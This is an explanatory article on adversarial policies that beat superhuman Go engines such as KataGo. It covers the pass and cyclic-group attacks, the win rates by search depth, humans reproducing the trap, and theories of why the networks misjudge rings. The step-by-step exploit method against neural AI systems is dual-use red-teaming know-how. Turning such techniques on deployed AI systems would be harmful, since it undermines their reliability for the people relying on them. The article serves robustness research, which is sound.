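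Wang described the scoring rule as a technicality that KataGo "was trained to be aware of". Another commenter in the same discussion replied that positions like these may be so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn them. On this view, the policy head only has to suggest moves, and search is there to catch its errors. Here, search catches the error as soon as it evaluates the result of both sides passing. The commenter also reported that Wu could get the bare network to make the losing pass, but not KataGo with even a tiny amount of search.

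The complaint about the rules fails, because KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and received as an input. The point about search does limit the result. Wang and colleagues had found a real flaw in a strong network, but they had not yet beaten a superhuman player. Without search, the 2022 network plays at about the level of a weak professional. They estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, well beyond the point where the pass attack stops working.

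Other critics, specialists in multi-agent systems, said it was textbook knowledge that simple self-play can produce exploitable players. The researchers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail.

### The rule that stopped it

To block the attack, Wang and colleagues hard-coded a rule into KataGo. The victim may pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. This territory is an area enclosed by pass-alive groups, with at most one point that does not touch them. The victim also may not play inside this territory, because when it cannot pass, it might otherwise fill in its own eyes and lose groups that were safe.

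With the pass-alive rule on, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. Playing with the rule against the same network without it, KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games when neither side searched and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

But the rule also created a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. The right move is to play elsewhere, or pass if nothing else is worth playing. In one seki position, the normal 2022 network passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the version with the rule has to play in the seki and loses by 25.5. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network rather than random parameters, learned to set up seki positions repeatedly. It beat KataGo with the rule and lost to KataGo without it. An attack that works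 only with the rule on may be exploiting the rule rather than the engine.

### How training arrived at the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack with the pass-alive rule on for every victim in the curriculum. The new adversary trained for 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used for the 2022 network. It trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train that network. Its share of the computing was larger than its share of the games because KataGo examined up to 131,072 positions for every move late in the curriculum. The last part of the training added little against a victim with 4,096 visits. An earlier version that had used 4.7% of the 2022 network's computing won 64.6% of its games against that victim, and one that had used 7.6% won 94%.

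An expert player on the team looked through sample games from different stages of training to see how the adversary's methods changed. At first it regularly beat only the weakest victim, through captures with no pattern a person could describe. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the 2022 network without search by surrounding a large group that had few liberties. The surrounding stones included many single ones that KataGo could have captured immediately, but KataGo played as if its group were safe. Often it filled one of the last two liberties to connect two of its groups and lost both. The target was only sometimes a cyclic group, and the method almost never worked when the network searched with 4,096 visits.

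From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked cyclic groups. For a long time it still struggled against victims that searched, because KataGo could usually save the group until just before the capture, and searching only a few moves ahead was enough to reveal the threat in time. Towards 500 million steps, the adversary began to create positions in which the group could no longer be saved several moves before the capture, and it started winning regularly against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

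One game against KataGo with 1,600 visits was typical. KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move, and a strong human would have agreed. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. From move 74 on, it used the small group as bait. KataGo surrounded the bait with stones that formed a closed loop, and the adversary surrounded that loop from outside over more than a hundred moves.

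Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that the expert thought even someone with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not catch up.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set this up, so its games rarely end close. In the sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it usually wins by more than 100 points, but it loses two games by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang's team studied ten of the adversary's losses and found a cyclic group, or one missing a single stone, in each. In four, the adversary could have captured the group at once or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. In some of these, it modelled the victim as playing without search, so it delayed the capture when the real victim was about to defend.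 In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with ordinary moves that may or may not have been responses to the threat. The method also needs space, and the adversary wins only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

### Results by amount of search

The adversary had trained only against victims that used the pass-alive rule. Wang and colleagues tested it against victims with and without the rule, always giving it 600 visits per move. The tests without the rule are the important check that the adversary was not exploiting the rule itself.

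| Victim's visits per move | Pass-alive rule | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | On | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | Off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Off | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Off | 50 | 36 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits the adversary did slightly better with the rule off, so its wins don't depend on the rule. The team also checked that the adversary wasn't winning any games through early passing.

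The results for a million visits and above are less precise. With 50 games at each setting, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's win rate is about 69% to 91% at a million visits and 57% to 84% at ten million. That is too few games to tell whether the tenfold increase made any difference, though both rates are clearly below the 97.3% at 4,096 visits. To finish the games in reasonable time, the team also ran the search in parallel, on 10 threads for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million, which tends to weaken an engine for a given number of visits. Even so, ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so an ordinary user could not escape the attack by giving KataGo more search.

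If the two sides played Black equally often, the victim's exploitability was at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 at 4,096 visits and, if the measured win rate is accurate, at least 0.44 at ten million. Both bounds exceed the 0.3 from Timbers and colleagues' attack at 800 visits, but the comparison is rough because the victims differ.

Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. With more, its win rate stayed level or perhaps fell. Its advantage seems to come from predicting what KataGo will overlook rather than from searching further ahead.

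### Why it matters that a novice beats the adversary

A high win rate alone doesn't show that the adversary has found a flaw in KataGo. A more efficient training method might produce a stronger Go engine with 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. That engine would also beat KataGo nearly every time, but only because it played better Go. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, meaning a third player who loses to KataGo and beats the adversary.

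Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, won both of his games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games* on the project's website. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by 253.5 and 314.5 points. The team then ran the cyclic adversary for a month on the Go server KGS, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

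The adversary has learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well, which is why a person can study its games and copy the method. Its 97.3% win rate would imply an Elo rating above 5,100, about 620 points above KataGo and well over a thousand above the best human, but it can lose to a beginner.

One weakness of the test against people is that the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have made much difference, because the adversary often does badly even against other KataGo networks. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the team had to train adversaries further to beat a later KataGo network, from December 2023.

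In the first stage of training, the adversary easily beat an early KataGo network, the weakest in the curriculum. Its win rate against this network fell as it learned to beat stronger ones. The expert who studied the games doubted that the weak network understood the trap any better than the stronger ones did. When far ahead, it often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

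## Can an amateur really do this, and against which engines?

Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, was the Go expert who analysed the adversary's games for Wang's team. He learned the method from those games and then used it, without computer help during play, against engines that top professionals normally can't beat. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, gives his rank as 6 dan. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, so Pelrine is near the top. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, compares him to an international master in chess, an unusually skilled player but not a professional.

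### One game, stage by stage

In a game that Wang and colleagues annotate, Pelrine played White against KataGo, which used 100,000 visits per move. By move 36 he had built the bait, a small group in the upper right for KataGo to surround. The LessWrong essay suggests a group with barely enough room to live, though stones that look dead also work. According to *Game analysis*, the adversary's bait is usually a square of four stones.

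KataGo then surrounded the bait. By move 95, Pelrine had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in its ring. A ring is safe if its owner defends it in time, and KataGo's fatal mistakes came later.

White also needs a second wall, outside the ring, and by move 122 Pelrine had surrounded the ring. This wall can be thin. According to the essay, it doesn't need two eyes as long as the ring can't break through to the rest of the board.

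From there White fills the ring's liberties one at a time. The race may look hopeless for White by a normal count, but the essay recommends starting anyway, because the engine usually plays elsewhere, often making the slack moves engines choose when far ahead. White has to answer some of its threats but can ignore many. By move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in the upper right, and it resigned.

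In the example ring from the first section, one move elsewhere can decide such a race. The letters mark the ring's five liberties. X is the engine (Black) and O is the human (White). We again assume that White's outer stones are alive and prevent Black from escaping.

```
. O O a O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X b
O X c d e X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

If it is Black's turn, Black plays c, White a, Black d, White b, and Black captures the six inner stones by playing e. The ring then has plenty of room inside and lives. If Black plays elsewhere, White plays a, Black c, White b, Black d, and White e. That last move fills the final liberty of both groups, but the opponent's stones come off first, so White captures the ring and the two stones Black has just added, 18 in all. White has to start with a and b because c, d and e are also liberties of White's own bait.

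A human defender would count this and act while the ring could still live, usually by capturing the bait, capturing some of the stones in the outer wall, connecting to safe stones elsewhere, or making two eyes. Pelrine's other games show how much time the engines had to save their rings. Leela Zero could have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it, but it lost the ring and resigned at move 199. In a game against a KataGo bot, Pelrine's outer wall had so many defects at move 141 that the bot could easily have made two eyes or captured key stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

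By the time the ring is nearly out of liberties, it is too late to save it. In another game against the same bot, the ring could no longer escape at move 189, though it still had several liberties, and the bot resigned at move 237.

Capturing the ring doesn't guarantee a win either, because the engine takes most of the board while the human prepares the trap. Each point that changes hands shifts the margin by two, so a player who is 60 points behind has to capture an area worth more than 30 points. The human therefore has to hold enough territory elsewhere throughout the attack.

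### Pelrine's results

Pelrine played his longest series on the KGS server against JBXKata005, a 9-dan bot that used a customised version of KataGo. It was the strongest bot available on the server at the time, and its operator had no connection to the research team.

| Engine | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Pelrine gave 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won at each handicap |
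| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won; no win rate given |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won; no win rate given |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |

*Human games* reports that in the one game he lost to JBXKata005, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points left to win. Fifteen games are enough to show that he could beat it regularly, since the 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. His nine games against Leela Zero give a much wider interval, from about 30% to 93%. At 100,000 visits, he beat a KataGo network that Wu had trained for a tournament and that Wang's team expected to be at least as strong as the 2022 network.

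In the most striking game, Pelrine gave the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra moves made before the game begins, and still won. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with that advantage would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. The extra stones made the bait slightly harder to set up, because the bot surrounded it from the start, but they didn't help the bot defend its ring.

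Some readers questioned whether this counts as a human victory. One commenter on the LessWrong essay called that description misleading, because people were only carrying out a strategy that a program had found with a great deal of computing. The essay's author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and we still say the player won. The engine's weakness is the same whoever deserves the credit. Pelrine had no access to the bot's network, its move probabilities or a large collection of its games, all of which would have made the attack easier to plan.

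### How strong does the player have to be?

Pelrine told the *Financial Times* that the trick is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, as Mezha.Media reports. A 6-dan player may underestimate the difficulty. The LessWrong essay says that its readers probably can't do it, and that the recipe is reliable only for people who already have good basic skills. The attacker has to keep the outer wall intact, recognise which threats need an answer, and judge whether the capture will be large enough.

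There is some evidence that weaker players can do this against an engine that searches less. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, on the Go server Online-Go, a user posted a win against a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts per move, under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. A member of RobertJasiek's thread links to the same discussion and describes the winner as a 5-kyu player (an ordinary club player, ten ranks below Pelrine). The member says the win happened about two months before news of Pelrine's games reached the forum.

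If the Online-Go bot used a network like the 2022 one, it was as strong as a good professional but probably not superhuman, since that network needs around 128 visits to reach superhuman strength. A 5-kyu player would normally have no chance against it. But this is a single game that the winner chose to report, so it is little evidence of how often such a player would succeed. Another user in the thread had already gotten a KataGo bot to give up a large group, but lost the game after neglecting the rest of the board.

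Other people have reproduced the attack. The MetaFilter post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) links to a video in which Nick Sibicky, a Go teacher, demonstrates it. Tony Wang mentions a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. The published wins against engines at clearly superhuman settings come mostly from strong players. Pelrine is an amateur, but the word could make readers think that anyone who knows the rules can do what he did.

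### The same weakness in other engines

Wang and colleagues also ran their adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two of the independently trained engines that Wu had tested by hand. Both engines used their final networks, Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings, each won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network playing with 128 visits, so both were probably superhuman.

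The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Both ranges are far below its win rate against KataGo.

Low as they are, these rates are much too high for a player of the adversary's general strength. On the Elo scale, a player who wins a share $p$ of games is rated

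$$400\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

points below the opponent. For $p = 0.035$, the gap is about 580 points. In the LessWrong discussion, Tony Wang applies this to the top-ranked human at the time, who was rated 3828. Anyone who won 3.5% of games against that player would have a rating of about 3250, good enough for the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so the same win rate against it would imply an even higher rating. Yet against people the adversary is only as strong as a novice, and a normal player at that level would expect to lose every one of these games.

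The way the adversary won is more direct evidence. Wang says its wins over both engines came from the cyclic attack. *Transfer*, the page with the game records, lists two wins over Leela Zero by more than 350 points, nearly the whole board. The team had turned off resignation, so Leela Zero kept playing after its position collapsed.

The adversary probably does so much worse against these engines because it trained against KataGo. Its search still uses KataGo's network to predict every reply, so it repeatedly mispredicts the other engines' moves. In the LessWrong discussion of the article by Gleave and colleagues, an experienced Go player adds that the adversary seems to have memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring. An opponent that plays slightly differently can leave such a sequence without recognising the trap.

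A person who understands the aim can adapt. This helps explain how Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Wu expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would also beat that engine consistently. Tony Wang is less sure how much the wrong model of the opponent matters.

Wang and colleagues report that human players outside their team have used the attack successfully against the remaining engines, which are Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Sai is another open-source engine, and FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent.

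| Engine | Adversary without retraining | Wins by people | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | Pelrine and others | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | Yes | Yes |
| Sai | No result reported | Yes | No result reported |
| FineArt | No result reported | Yes | Yes |
| Golaxy | No result reported | No individual win reported | Yes |

The misjudged positions for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo come from Wu's tests, and those for FineArt and Golaxy, another strong Chinese engine, come from a Bilibili video. Tony Wang points out that an engine can misjudge a position set up by hand and still never let an opponent reach it in a game. People later beat FineArt, which removed that doubt for it. The published evidence for Golaxy is weaker, although *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, lists it among the engines on which cyclic attacks work.

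FineArt also shows that keeping an engine private doesn't prevent the attack. A player can learn the method from games against an open engine such as KataGo and then try it on a closed one.

### Ke Jie's claim

In August 2026 the Chinese professional Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best engines by playing like fools. The source is 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal. Ke Jie said that researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and that people then found they could copy the weak one and win even after giving the engine nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw.

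The account fits the work of Wang's team and the games that followed, but the article reports no such game by Ke Jie himself. 新浪网's *柯洁用“装弱智”法赢AI围棋？* (2026), published two days later, says that he beat FineArt in nine-stone games and that FineArt's developers fixed the flaw after three straight losses. This second article gives no game records, and a note at the end says that an AI wrote it, so his victories are unconfirmed.

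The explanation in 新浪网 is also doubtful. 新浪网 recommends playing pointless opening moves, filling in one's own eyes and throwing stones away, claiming that this makes the engine take its opponent for a weak player and defend less carefully. But KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will reply as well as KataGo itself would.

Nonsense play alone doesn't work either. None of Wang and colleagues' simple programs, including one that mirrored KataGo's last move, did well once the 2022 network used at least 4 visits. With the pass-alive rule on, they failed even against the network without search, apart from a rare win by the mirror program. Foolish-looking moves are useful in the cyclic attack because they help build and surround a ring.

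### Shin Jin-seo's match

A month before Ke Jie's remark, a professional had beaten KataGo in a public match, apparently without any trick. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won two games out of three in Seoul in July 2026, according to The Korea Times. He received two handicap stones, which Lantz, in *Go Lives*, describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Before the deciding game began, KataGo's evaluation gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. Many experts had nevertheless predicted that winning one game would be a success.

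The time limits also helped Shin. 羅 (2026), in *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*, reports that Shin had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Shin's estimated chance of winning fell sharply from 99% at around move 70 of the first game, which he lost, and at around move 160 of the second, which he recovered to win.

In the third and deciding game, he avoided complicated fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. A successful cyclic attack usually ends in a huge capture, but this game didn't, and neither report mentions a captured ring in the other two.

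Shin looked for more ordinary weaknesses, and spent months studying KataGo before the match. Afterwards he said that he had given up his own style for very defensive play, as NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* reports. He also noticed that KataGo, unlike a human, didn't gamble when it was behind. This makes sense for an engine trained against itself, because a risky move that works only if the opponent makes a mistake will usually fail against an equally strong engine.

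Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. Shin, the best player in the world, received two stones from KataGo and still lost a game. The engines and conditions differed, and KataGo's developers had been training it on cyclic positions since December 2022. Pelrine's win shows how badly an engine can play in one kind of position, while Shin's result is better evidence of how strong KataGo is in an ordinary game. Shin said after the match that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones.

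## Why does the engine fail to see the danger?

When KataGo loses to the cyclic adversary, it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. Wang and colleagues measured the error of these forecasts with cross-entropy. If the engine forecasts a win with probability $p$ and then loses, the error is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.69 for a forecast of 50% and 4.6 for 99%. In the games the adversary won, the average error of a victim with 4,096 visits stayed above its usual self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

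Sometimes the engine's estimate swings sharply before it settles. In one randomly chosen game, it jumped up and down between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a stone at the same spot. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo's confident estimates suggest that the network has learned some rule for judging groups that gives a clear but wrong answer for rings. If the estimates were uncertain, they would be closer to 50%.

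### How a network could miscount a ring

David Wu proposed what the rule might be in comments on the LessWrong essay about superhuman Go engines. He notes that convolutions only pass information between neighbouring points, so information about one end of a long group needs dozens of layers to reach the other end. Training has to find a useful calculation for each layer separately. The layers that average over the whole board are a shortcut, but an average doesn't show which group a liberty belongs to.

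A simple way to count a group's liberties under these conditions is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and a total of three arrives from the east, the network passes four on to the west. If a total of one arrives from the west, it passes two on to the east.

We can write this as a rule. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties credited to stone $i$, where a liberty that touches two stones of the group is credited to only one of them. In each step, the total that goes from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

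$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

All totals start at zero, and the sum adds the previous step's totals from every stone connected to $i$ except $j$. The estimate at stone $i$ is $\ell_i$ plus all the totals that have reached it. Leaving out $j$ stops a total from going straight back to the stone it came from. If every branch of the group ends, this is enough to count each liberty exactly once. In a ring, the totals keep circulating and count the same liberties again.

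The example ring from the first section has 16 Black stones and five liberties, marked a to e. On the right, a White stone replaces the Black stone at the ring's upper right corner.

```
    closed              broken
. O O a O O .       . O O a O O .
O X X X X X O       O X X X X O O
O X O O O X O       O X O O O X O
O X O O O X b       O X O O O X b
O X c d e X O       O X c d e X O
O X X X X X O       O X X X X X O
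. O O O O O .       . O O O O O .
```

The broken group has the same five liberties. White's inner stones are still trapped, because the new White stone touches them only diagonally. So the capturing race is the same on both boards, but the rule gives very different counts.

| Steps | Estimated liberties, closed ring | Estimated liberties, broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 or 6 | 2 to 5 |
| 16 | 10 or 11 | 5 |
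| 24 | 15 or 16 | 5 |
| 40 | 25 or 26 | 5 |

Each cell shows the range across the stones of the group. The 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for a total to travel around this ring more than twice in each direction. With five liberties, Black loses the race by playing elsewhere, as the earlier example showed, but with 25 Black could ignore the ring for a long time.

This is an illustration, and nobody has found this exact calculation inside KataGo. A real network may also evaluate a ring this small correctly. Wu expects no trouble with small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops appear constantly in training.

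In the post that luigi quotes, Wu describes the faulty rule more loosely, as walking along the group in every direction and counting eyes or liberties until the group ends. A ring with one eye would then seem to have two and look permanently safe. Miscounted eyes may matter more than miscounted liberties. KataGo's inputs already mark groups with one, two or three liberties, so an inflated liberty count should be corrected as the ring runs out of them. Yet the engine often detects the danger only one move before the capture, which an inflated liberty count alone doesn't explain well.

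### Why self-play leaves the error alone

A correct count has to keep track of which stones and liberties it has already included. A familiar programming mistake is to write code that explores connected points without recording where it has been, which works on anything shaped like a tree but fails on loops. Wu argues that keeping such a record would take up more of KataGo's network capacity and be harder to learn, with very little benefit.

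He estimates that large rings whose safety is in any doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Even when a ring does appear, the wrong rule often gives the right answer. A false eye is a point whose surrounding stones aren't all connected to each other elsewhere, so the opponent can threaten to capture some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, those stones may be connected around the ring, which makes the false eye a real one. A ring with two such eyes is alive, and players call it a two-headed dragon. As Wu says in luigi's thread, many rings in ordinary games survive for reasons like this, so a network that treats them all as safe seldom loses because of it.

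Both players in self-play also use the same network. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal that reasons the same way may discourage exploration. If both sides overestimate a ring's safety, the attacker has no reason to surround it and the defender has no reason to save it. The game then ends with the ring still on the board, and the win signal reinforces the mistaken judgement.

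### Does the closed ring cause the error?

KataGo's ownership predictions forecast which groups will survive, so they offer a way to test Wu's idea without looking inside the network. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu describes making small edits to many positions, such as adding or removing a connection, an eye or a liberty, and comparing the predictions. The big error appeared when he added a connection that closed a group into a ring. Merely surrounding another group didn't produce it, and neither did changing whether the neighbouring groups were alive, as long as the correct result of the race stayed the same.

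On LessWrong, Wu illustrates this with three positions. In each, one group surrounds another, but the surrounding group links back to itself only in the first. Only positions of that kind cause trouble, and they do so whether most of the liberties lie outside the ring or are shared with the group inside.

Someone objected to Wu that miscounting couldn't fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that his explanation predicts this, since those problems contain no large ring.

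Wang and colleagues made a similar edit to a position they built by hand. Swapping the colours of two adjacent stones broke the ring without changing the score, any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a position from one of Pelrine's games, where changing the colour of a single stone affected the score by at most one point.

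This is good evidence that closing the ring triggers the error, although Wu gives no count of his positions and no figures for the predictions. It is weaker evidence of how the calculation goes wrong, because double counting would produce these results, but so would any other rule that treats large rings as safe.

Some older experiments support the idea that information travels along a group step by step. Wu trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the whole board. Their ownership predictions along a large group showed how far information about one or two eyes had spread. Beyond a certain distance from the eyes, the networks no longer rated stones of the same group as definitely alive.

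RobertJasiek objected in his thread that all of this was guesswork about a black box. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu replied, but he thought the account was probably right in outline, though it lacked the details of the mechanism. On LessWrong, he said he was more than 70% confident in a looser claim than the counting rule, that the main cause is convolutions combined with a shortage of ring positions in training.

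### Traces inside the network

To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues looked at the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The team made two kinds of comparison, both without search.

The first comparison used the same ring position on nine networks from KataGo's training run, with the 2022 network in the middle. The last two had already trained on some cyclic positions and judged some of them better. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the newest network's activations gradually diverged from the others, and from around layer 21 the last two networks both differed sharply from the rest. At layer 26, two or three of the newest network's channels differed from the 2022 network's over the whole board.

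The second comparison used only the 2022 network and gave it pairs of positions, one with the ring closed and one with it broken. The same channels at layer 26 stood out, and they also stood out, more faintly, in a position where the ring was safe. As a check, the team moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels did not stand out.

A few channels respond to whether a large ring is closed, and retraining on cyclic positions changes those same channels. Two separate comparisons point to them, so a coincidence is unlikely, but the sample is only a handful of positions. Wang and colleagues doubt that the error begins at layer 26, because the networks already differ in earlier layers. They suggest altering these channels directly as a next step. If that made the network judge rings correctly, it would show that the channels help cause the error rather than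 just reflect it.

Nobody has yet traced how the network counts liberties. In the LessWrong discussion where Wu set out his idea, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network said that one group had tried a related liberty-counting problem and hadn't gotten very far.

### Why search doesn't correct the network

Search is supposed to catch the network's mistakes, and it stopped the pass attack at 32 or more visits. In that attack, the adversary punishes the mistake on the next move by passing too, so a short search reaches the end of the game and gets the true result from the rules. But the adversary may not capture a ring until many moves after the mistake. Until the search gets that far, it depends on the same value head that misjudges the ring.

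This example applies the PUCT formula to invented numbers, because nobody has published the probabilities that KataGo gives to moves that would save a ring. Suppose one move saves the ring and every other move loses it, but the value head gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning whichever move it plays, which is 0.98 on the search's scale from −1 to 1.

The policy head is the first obstacle. A move that the search hasn't tried has no average value yet, so KataGo gives it a provisional one, which Wang and colleagues write as

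$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{parent}} - \beta\sqrt{\sum_{c\ \text{tried}} P(c)}$$

Here $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the average value of the current position, the sum is over the policy probabilities of the moves already tried, and $\beta$ is a constant that discourages trying new moves. Once the search has tried all the likely moves, the sum is close to 1, so with $\beta = 0.2$ the saving move starts at about 0.78.

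As long as the tried moves all look equally good, the search divides its $N$ playouts among them roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Each then has an exploration bonus of about $1.1/\sqrt{N}$. The saving move, with probability $P$, gets its first playout when

$$0.78 + 1.1\,P\sqrt{N} > 0.98 + \frac{1.1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With $P$ at 1%, this takes about 500 playouts. At 0.1% it takes about 35,000, and at 0.01% about 3.3 million. An engine using 4,096 visits would therefore never search a move with a probability of 0.1%.

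The value head is the larger obstacle. When the search tries the saving move, the network returns a value of 0.98, no higher than for the alternatives. KataGo's small bonus for winning by more points may favour a move that gains territory elsewhere. The search can prefer the saving move only after it finds the capture that makes the other moves lose.

Suppose the capture takes four moves by the adversary and the policy head gives each a 10% probability. While every position along the way still looks won for KataGo, only about one playout in 10,000 follows all four. When one reaches the capture, its result of −1 lowers the average over 10,000 playouts from 0.98 to 0.9798. Later playouts return to the adversary's winning moves more often, because the search assumes that the opponent picks its best replies. But at each of its own turns, KataGo has other replies that only delay the loss. The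 search has to refute these too, and each initially looks like a near-certain win.

### How much search would be enough?

More search lowers the adversary's win rate, but that doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better. It might instead build fewer of them, or play moves that the adversary predicts less well. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the engine on fixed positions. Pelrine went through games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, whose training had stopped at victims with 256 visits. He picked ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win and the right and wrong moves were clear. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

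They also tested six short traps, in which only three moves separate the deciding move from the capture.

| Visits | Solved, of ten last-chance positions | Solved, of six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo still couldn't solve the remaining short trap with a million visits, but it did with 2.5 million. If each turn offers 150 legal moves, there are about 3.4 million possible sequences of three moves. KataGo's search was hardly more efficient here than trying them all, although in ordinary positions it searches much further ahead with far fewer visits.

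The adversary also adapted to deeper search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the earlier version against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at ten million. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it in the first set and 8.4 moves after in the second, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. All of the final version's traps in this sample were at least five moves long.

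Finally, the team took five positions from games in which the adversary had beaten KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits for each, about a hundred times what engines use in typical computer tournaments. It still chose a losing move in all five. An expert chose these small samples by hand, but together they suggest that more search can correct KataGo's play in a particular ring position, while an adversary that trains against KataGo can still find positions where search fails.

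### A Go engine built on a transformer

All the engines known to have the weakness in 2023 probably used convolutions, and all of them learned in much the same way, so comparing them couldn't show whether the convolutions or the training caused it. Asked whether another kind of network would do better, Wu said he had no idea and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, keeping the inputs and output layers. The transformer divides the board into small patches, 2 by 2 points in their engine, and uses attention, a mechanism that lets every patch draw on information from every other patch within a single layer. The network therefore does not have to pass liberty counts from stone to stone.

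The engine learned entirely from its own games, so it can't have copied the error from a convolutional engine. Training began with a 4-layer network and moved on to 8 and then 16 layers, and each larger network was first trained on games by the smaller ones. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days in total, less than 4% of the 2022 network's training compute.

The result was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but still very strong. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits and 3974 with 65,536, compared with 3877 for the highest rating any human had reached. They ran it at 65,536 visits on the KGS server, using a parallel search that probably weakened it somewhat, and it rose as high as ninth place over 1,000 ranked games.

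In three commissioned games against professionals, the engine from Tseng's team beat Yilun Yang (7 dan) and split two games with Ryan Li (4 dan). Li won one of them with the flying dagger opening. KataGo had also been weak in this opening until Wu used a set of positions to fix the weakness. Tseng's team didn't have those positions, and their engine developed the same weakness.

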